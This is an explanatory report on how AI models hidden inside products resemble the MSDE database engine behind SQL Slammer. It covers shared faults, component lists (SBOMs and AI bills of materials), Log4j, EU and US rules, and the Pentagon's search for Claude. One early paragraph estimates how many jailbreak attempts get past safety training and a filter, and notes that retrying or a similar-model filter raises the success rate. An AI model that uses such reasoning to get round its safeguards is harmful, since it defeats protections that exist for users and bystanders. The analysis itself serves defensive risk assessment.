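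Repair is the biggest difference between hosted models and MSDE. Many copies of MSDE still lacked the patch after six months, whereas Anthropic ended its September 2026 outage in about three hours without contacting any owners. An embedded copy of an open-weight model is closer to MSDE, because its repair depends on a vendor that may have changed the model, renamed it or gone out of business. But a vendor that runs the copy on its own computers, as Cursor does, can also repair it for all its customers at once. The hardest copies to reach are those on customers' own machines.

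Slammer also spread by itself. A hosted model's failure does not spread from the products that use it to products that use other models. At most, it may add to the load on other models if vendors or users switch to them. A weakness in an open-weight model spreads when people choose to copy the model, which can take months. A malicious instruction could in principle spread between AI agents that read each other's messages, but none of the faults described here spread that way.

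The harm to bystanders is therefore usually less direct. A hotel guest might be unable to change a booking because the hotel's assistant has stopped working, or a criminal might use a poorly protected product to write convincing fraud letters. Shared mistakes can be harder to escape. If five employers use products that all misread the same foreign qualification, an applicant may be turned down for all five jobs, while each employer sees only one ordinary rejection.

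Chance also matters more with models. Slammer's packet infected any vulnerable machine that received it, but the same harmful request may work on one product and fail on another. The vendor's filter may also stop it. Suppose 70 percent of attacks get past a model's safety training and a separate filter blocks 80 percent of those. Then 14 percent of attacks, or about one in seven, succeed. But an attacker can keep trying, so the filter may only delay the attack. If the filter runs on a similar model, it may also miss the requests that got past the first, and more than 14 percent would succeed.

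### An invented example with 40 products

Suppose an organisation uses 40 AI products, and 18 of them run on the same model. The organisation can name the underlying model for only 10 of the 40. It then learns that the shared model has a serious fault.

If the 10 are a random selection, the number of affected products the organisation can expect to find among them is:

10 × 18 ÷ 40 = 4.5

The organization would find 4 or 5 affected products slightly more than half the time, and between 3 and 6 about 86 percent of the time. If it found 4 or 5, another 13 or 14 would remain among the 30 products whose model it cannot name. To find them, it would have to ask up to 30 vendors.

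In practice, the 10 are probably not random. Vendors like to advertise a famous model, so if the fault were in one, the organisation might recognise 8 or 9 of the 18. If the fault were in an open-weight model that vendors had renamed, the organisation might recognise none.

The missing names matter more when the fault is an inherited weakness than when it is an outage. In an outage, the affected products stop working, so staff will notice many of them without a list. Staff are less likely to notice an inherited weakness, because the products work normally until someone attacks them.

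The organisation may also have less protection than it thinks. If it picked a backup for each product at random from the other 39, each of the 18 products on the faulty model would have a 44 percent chance (17 in 39) of getting a backup that runs on the same model. It could choose backups that run on other models, but only from products whose model it knows.

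## Lists of components, from software to AI models

An owner who has to ask every vendor what its product contains may wait weeks for answers, and some vendors will not know. A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a machine-readable list of the components in a software product, which the vendor prepares in advance. When someone finds a flaw in a component, a program can search the lists and report which products contain that component. Owners of products with MSDE had no such lists in January 2003.

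### An entry for MSDE

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency's (CISA's) *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026) sets out what the agency and 17 partner organisations agreed an SBOM should contain. Kaseya's Virtual System Administrator is a good example because Kaseya told CERT exactly which version of the database engine the product contained.

| Field | What it records | Entry for the engine in Virtual System Administrator |
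|---|---|---|
| Component name | The maker's name for it, with any alternatives | SQL Server 2000 Desktop Engine, also MSDE 2000 |
| Producer | Who created the component | Microsoft |
| Version | The exact release | 8.00.194 |
| Identifier | A code that flaw databases also use | The code for MSDE 2000 |
| Relationship | What contains what | Virtual System Administrator includes MSDE 2000 |
| Hash | A number worked out from the file, which changes if the file does | Kaseya could have calculated it |
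| Licence | The terms of use | Microsoft's terms for redistribution |

The list also records who wrote it, when and with which tool. A digital signature lets the recipient check that nobody has altered it.

Suppose a company had held this list in July 2002 and had a program that compared new flaw notices with its SBOMs. On 25 July, when Microsoft added MSDE 2000 to its bulletin, the program would have found the identifier, checked the version and followed the relationship from the engine up to Virtual System Administrator. It would then have needed the company's inventory to find the computers that ran the product, because an SBOM doesn't record where a product is installed.

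Six months before the worm, the administrator would have learned that a tool for managing computers needed a SQL Server patch. From the version number, the administrator would also have known that this copy needed Service Pack 2 before it could accept the patch, and would have had time to ask Kaseya for help.

A list also saves work when a product is safe. The entry for MonTel's default installation would have shown MSDE 1.0, which lacked the flaw, so the program would not have raised an alarm. CISA wants lists to be complete enough that if a component is missing from a product's list, the recipient can conclude that the component's flaws do not affect the product. The SQLSecurity.com list was still growing five weeks after the outbreak, so nobody could safely draw that conclusion from it.

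### Where the matching fails

A flaw notice has to name the right component. Microsoft's first bulletin named only SQL Server 2000, so a program that checked a component list against it on 24 July would have missed the entry for MSDE.

Lists also go out of date. CISA asks for a new SBOM with every release, but the vendor's list does not record what the owner changes afterwards. If an owner had patched Kaseya's engine, the program would still have raised a false alarm, because the list would have shown the version Kaseya shipped. An outdated list can also miss a real flaw, which is worse. WebBoard's customers probably got the flaw through an upgrade, and a customer still using the 1999 list would have been checking for flaws in an engine that was no longer there.

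An entry without a version, like many on the SQLSecurity.com list, doesn't show whether a product contains MSDE 1.0 or MSDE 2000. A wrong version, as in that list's entry for Kaseya, can hide a vulnerable copy. CISA tells people who write SBOMs to state whether they don't know a missing detail or are withholding it, so that the recipient knows what to ask.

Two lists may also use different names for the same component, or the same name for different ones, as happened with "MSDE". Identifiers are supposed to solve this, but CISA acknowledges that no universal system for identifying software exists yet.

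Components also contain other components. Telemate.Net's product contained MSDE, and its partners' products contained Telemate.Net, so a partner could have listed Telemate.Net without listing MSDE. Under the American guidance of 2021, a list needed to include only top-level components such as Telemate.Net. The 2026 version extends this to components at every level, because the tools for finding them have improved.

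Small omissions still add up along a chain of vendors. If three vendors in a row each record 90 percent of the components they should, the owner's list will include only about 73 percent of the most deeply embedded components (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9).

### The search for Log4j

In December 2021 organisations around the world had to find Log4j, another component that few of them had knowingly chosen. Log4j is free software that records what a program does, and programmers had built it into thousands of products written in Java. In 2013 its volunteer developers accepted a feature that could replace part of a log message with data from another computer. An attacker who got the right text into a log, for example by typing it into a form, could make the program fetch code from the attacker's server and run it.

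An engineer at the Chinese company Alibaba privately reported the Log4j flaw on 24 November 2021. It became public on 9 December, and a repaired version followed the next day. MSDE owners had six months to install the patch before the worm appeared, but attackers were already using the Log4j flaw when the repair came out. Five days after the disclosure, the internet company Cloudflare was seeing 400 attempts a second to exploit it.

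The fullest account of the response is the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022). The US government had set up the board to study major security incidents, and Log4j was its first case. The board contacted nearly 80 organisations and individuals. One federal department reported spending 33,000 hours on Log4j, or about a year's work for 16 people. That figure covers the whole response, including repairs, so the search alone took less time.

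Log4j's developers did not know who used it, and there was no list of the products that contained it. On 13 December CISA opened a public list of affected products, and many outside researchers added to it. This was much faster than in 2003, when CERT contacted most of the vendors in its table more than five weeks after the outbreak. But in both cases outsiders had to assemble the list after the flaw was public.

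Some organisations already had SBOMs in 2021. The Cyber Safety Review Board spoke to groups representing them, and none reported having used the lists to find vulnerable copies of Log4j. The board blamed inconsistent descriptions, missing version numbers and a lack of software that could read the lists automatically. This is strong evidence against the SBOMs of 2021 but weaker evidence against the idea of an SBOM, because a list has to be complete and searchable to serve its purpose.

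Versions mattered because researchers kept finding further flaws, and the developers released four repaired versions between 10 and 28 December. An owner who had listed only "Log4j 2" could not tell whether a product had the first repair, the last one or none.

The organisations that coped best already knew where they used Log4j and had people ready to act. Others had to wait for their vendors to supply an upgrade. While they waited, some deleted the file that contained the faulty feature, and others blocked suspicious traffic or disconnected the affected machines.

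By July 2022 the Cyber Safety Review Board knew of no significant attack on critical infrastructure through Log4j, and attackers had generally used the flaw less than many experts had predicted. The board warned that the true number of attacks could be higher because reporting is mostly voluntary. It expected vulnerable copies to remain in use for a decade or longer.

### American guidance and European law

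US policy on SBOMs began with President Biden's May 2021 order on the security of software sold to the federal government. In 2022 the Office of Management and Budget, which sets rules for federal agencies, told them to obtain signed statements from vendors about how they developed their software, and let agencies also ask for SBOMs. The Cyber Safety Review Board wanted the government to go further and use its purchasing rules to avoid software whose components it could not trace.

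In January 2026, however, the budget office issued memorandum M-26-05, which withdrew its 2022 rules and let each agency decide what to ask of vendors. Agencies can still require an SBOM by contract. CISA's revised elements, published six months after the memorandum, create no new requirements.

Some buyers do insist on lists of components. Contractors that want to work on Golden Dome, the planned American missile defence system, will have to document components throughout their supply chain, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Software Bill of Materials Guidance for Government Contractors* (2025). A defence department can make that a condition of a contract, but a dentist who buys an appointment program has much less bargaining power.

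As adopted in 2024, the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers of software and connected devices to include an SBOM in their technical documentation from 11 December 2027. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have also had to report a flaw in their product to the authorities, and inform affected users, once they learn that attackers are exploiting it.

The Act requires the list to cover at least the top-level components, so it can be shallow. Under that minimum, Kaseya would have had to list MSDE, but one of Telemate.Net's partners might have listed only Telemate.Net. Manufacturers must show the list to a supervising authority that asks for it, but they don't have to give it to customers, so an owner in Europe may never see even a complete SBOM.

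### The argument over cost

The budget office said it made the change because the earlier rules were burdensome and unproven and put compliance ahead of real investment in security. It objected mainly to the signed statements, but the same complaint applies to SBOMs. Experts told the Cyber Safety Review Board that cataloguing components in depth could take a prohibitive amount of labour. CISA concedes that cloud software can change so often that a new list for every change might overwhelm both the vendor and its customers.

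Lists also produce false alarms. A product may contain a faulty component but never use the faulty part, and administrators can waste days on such cases. Office XP would have been an example in 2003, because MSDE was on the CD but did nothing until someone installed it.

Supporters of SBOMs have a good answer to the complaint about labour, because tools now generate and read the lists. CISA considers these tools far more capable than those of 2021. Vendors can also reduce false alarms by publishing a second machine-readable file, in a format such as Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX), that states whether a flaw actually affects their product. If a vendor wrongly stated that a product was not affected, its owner would be left exposed.

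As a rough estimate, an organisation with 500 products that spends two hours a year on the SBOM for each would spend 1,000 hours a year. If good lists had saved a fifth of the 33,000 hours that the federal department spent on Log4j, that would be 6,600 hours. The lists would then save as much time as they take if a flaw of that size came every six or seven years. Slammer and Log4j were almost 19 years apart, so rare disasters alone might not justify the work. But people find smaller flaws in common components all the time, and an organisation can use the same lists for those.

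The calculation leaves out the vendor's cost of making the list. Because most of the savings go to customers, too few vendors may supply good lists unless a law or contract requires them to. A list could also help an attacker choose targets, although Slammer's author did not need one.

### What an AI bill of materials adds

An ordinary SBOM can include the software around an AI model, but it has no fields for the model's training data or the model it was derived from. An AI bill of materials covers the models, datasets and software components inside an AI product. The cybersecurity agencies of the G7 countries, working with the European Commission, agreed on a minimum version in May 2026. It has 50 elements in seven groups, which cover the list itself, the whole AI system, its models, the datasets, the infrastructure, security measures and performance (G7 Cybersecurity Working Group, 2026).

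A component list for Cursor's Composer 2 could have shown customers which model it was built on. The producer element may name several companies, including those that did the later training, so it would have listed both Moonshot and Cursor. The model's description should include its lineage, meaning the models it came from through further training or distillation, so it would have named Kimi K2.5. The developer Fynn had to intercept Cursor's traffic to find this out.

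For a toy such as Kumma, FoloToy would have had to write "unknown" for the model's hash, because it never had the GPT-4o file to calculate one from. But the system entries include the outside services that a product sends data to, so FoloToy could have named OpenAI's API there. Since users could switch models on a website, an accurate list would have needed an entry for every model on offer.

AI makes some weaknesses of ordinary SBOMs worse. A model maker can update a hosted model without a new release of the vendor's product, so the vendor might not know its list is out of date. A vendor that sends each request to whichever model is cheapest at that moment would have to list every model it might use, and the owner still could not tell which one gave a particular answer. A developer that secretly distilled another company's model is unlikely to record that model under lineage. Fingerprinting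 could help an owner check a suspicious entry.

Finding flaws with the list also requires records of known flaws to check it against. The flaw Slammer exploited had a bulletin number and a set of affected versions, and security databases hold similar records for dangerous model files. A model's weakness to a particular kind of jailbreak often has no such record, and nobody issues a security notice when several models misread the same legal rule. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group acknowledges that the list is not enough by itself and that organisations have to connect it to scanning tools and security advisories.

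CISA names SPDX and CycloneDX as the two widely used SBOM formats, and current versions of both can describe models and datasets. The CISA and G7 guidance still differ in small ways. For example, CISA asks for one producer for each component, whereas the G7 list allows several for a model, so a program that reads both kinds of list has to handle both cases.

The G7 list is voluntary. According to Morgan Lewis' *US CISA G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026), it may still become a reference point for contracts and purchasing. CISA added no elements of its own for AI.

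### What the EU AI Act passes on

Article 53 of the EU AI Act requires the maker of a general-purpose model to give documentation to companies that intend to build it into their own AI systems. The documentation must explain what the model can and cannot do, and must cover its permitted uses, release date, size, licence, technical requirements, and the type and origin of its training data. This requirement has applied to new models since 2 August 2025. Makers of models that were on the market before then have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

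The Act makes an exception for models under a free and open-source licence, unless they belong to the most powerful class, which it treats as a systemic risk. A vendor that downloads a smaller open-weight model may therefore have only the information its publisher chose to post.

A vendor that alters a model can become a model maker under the EU AI Act. The European Commission's guidelines set a threshold for the computing power used in the alteration, at one third of what went into the original model. Cursor says its training of Composer 2 used about three times as much computing power as the Kimi base, far above the threshold. If Cursor offers Composer 2 in the EU, it probably has to document its changes for any company that builds on the model. A programmer who uses Cursor to write code is not building on the model in that sense and has no right to the documentation.

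The information therefore reaches the vendor but not the product's owner. The Act requires products such as chatbots to make clear that people are dealing with AI, but it does not require the vendor to name the model. A parent would learn that a toy uses AI but could still be unable to find out which company made the model.

| Rule or guidance | What it covers | Position in December 2026 | Who gets the information |
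|---|---|---|---|
| CISA's minimum elements | Software components at every depth | Voluntary | A buyer whose contract requires it |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | At least the top-level software components | SBOM duty starts on 11 December 2027 | Authorities that ask; customers only if the manufacturer agrees |
| G7 minimum elements | Models, datasets and other parts of an AI system | Voluntary | A buyer whose contract requires it |
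| EU AI Act, Article 53 | A model's abilities, limits and technical details | In force for models released since August 2025 | Companies that build on the model |

None of these gives an ordinary owner a right to see which components or models are inside a product. A large customer can demand the list in a contract, but everyone else has to rely on the vendor to share it voluntarily, as owners of products containing MSDE did.

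### The Pentagon's search for Claude

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over the limits on Claude forced American defence contractors to search their systems for the company's models. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth formally declared the models a supply chain risk on 3 March 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on the court's opinion.

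Three days later the department's chief information officer ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days. The order also required companies to stop using them on Pentagon work by 2 September, The Hill reported.

In February, before the declaration, the Pentagon asked the arms maker Lockheed to analyse how far it relied on Anthropic, and planned to ask the other major contractors, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). A spokesperson for Boeing's defence division said it had no active contracts with Anthropic, which leaves open whether the division used a product from another supplier that contained Claude.

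Palantir, for example, used Claude in its digital mission control platform, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Vows Legal Fight Against Pentagon Sanction in AI Feud*. Both Palantir and the Pentagon knew this. Ordinary office products, such as a translation service or a program for sorting CVs, were harder cases because their vendors might have used Claude without advertising it.

Contractors also had to know which work each product was used for. MeriTalk explained in April that they could not use Claude for Pentagon work but could use it elsewhere. Microsoft concluded that it could keep working with Anthropic on projects outside defence. A company whose staff used the same Claude-based writing assistant on a military contract and a civilian one had to separate the two uses or give up the assistant.

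Four months after the removal order, the Air Force Research Laboratory gave its contractors 23 days to find every use of Anthropic's products in their systems. Breaking Defense (2026) obtained the laboratory's memo of 9 July, which told contractors to report those uses by 1 August and remove the products by 1 September. By the date of the memo, the deadline for the whole department had moved to 29 September, almost four weeks later than in the March order.

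In July contractors were receiving requests from agencies and larger contractors to identify Claude, remove it and certify that they no longer used it. Mayer Brown's *DoW's Anthropic Ban Goes Live* (2026) reports that the wording differed between agencies and even between offices of the same agency. A company with several military customers might have had to search more than once, or certify slightly different things about the same systems.

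A contractor could search its invoices, accounts and network traffic for signs of Anthropic, but it had to ask the vendor about any product that sent requests through the vendor's own servers. If it then signed a certificate, it was vouching for answers it often could not check. McCarter & English warned that contractors faced legal as well as technical risks and advised them to document their work.

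If each product had come with an AI bill of materials, contractors could have done most of this by searching the producer field for "Anthropic". The G7 agencies had published their list only two months before the laboratory's memo, so few vendors could have had a bill of materials ready. None of these accounts gives the number of hidden copies contractors found, so the episode is good evidence of the work such a search requires but does not show how common embedded copies of Claude were.

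The courts have disagreed about the ban. Anthropic sued in both California and Washington because the government had used two different laws. In August a judge in California ruled that the designation challenged there was illegal (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*). On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority thought Claude's restrictions and the contract dispute could make it unreliable for military operations (ABC News, 2026, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*). The dissenting judge objected that a company which openly enforces its restrictions is not the kind of risk the law describes.

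The California ruling remained in effect, but the Washington decision let the Pentagon continue removing Claude and keep it out of defence work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*). On 20 November, Morse still expected the court to grant the request (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). A rehearing would not by itself lift the ban, so contractors have to keep Claude out of their Pentagon work in the meantime.

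### Encryption in unknown places

Owners may soon have to search for algorithms as well. On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI announced in *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* that each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They saw no immediate threat to the public, and the weaknesses do not affect the newer American standards designed to resist quantum computers. Three days earlier the US National Security Agency had urged the most sensitive American networks to move to those standards faster, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026). To switch, an owner needs a cryptographic inventory, a list of the algorithms in use and the programs and devices that use them. An SBOM is a useful start, but it may not name the algorithms inside the components it lists.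 Anthropic and OpenAI have not named the affected algorithms, so for now owners can list the algorithms they use but cannot check the list for the affected ones.
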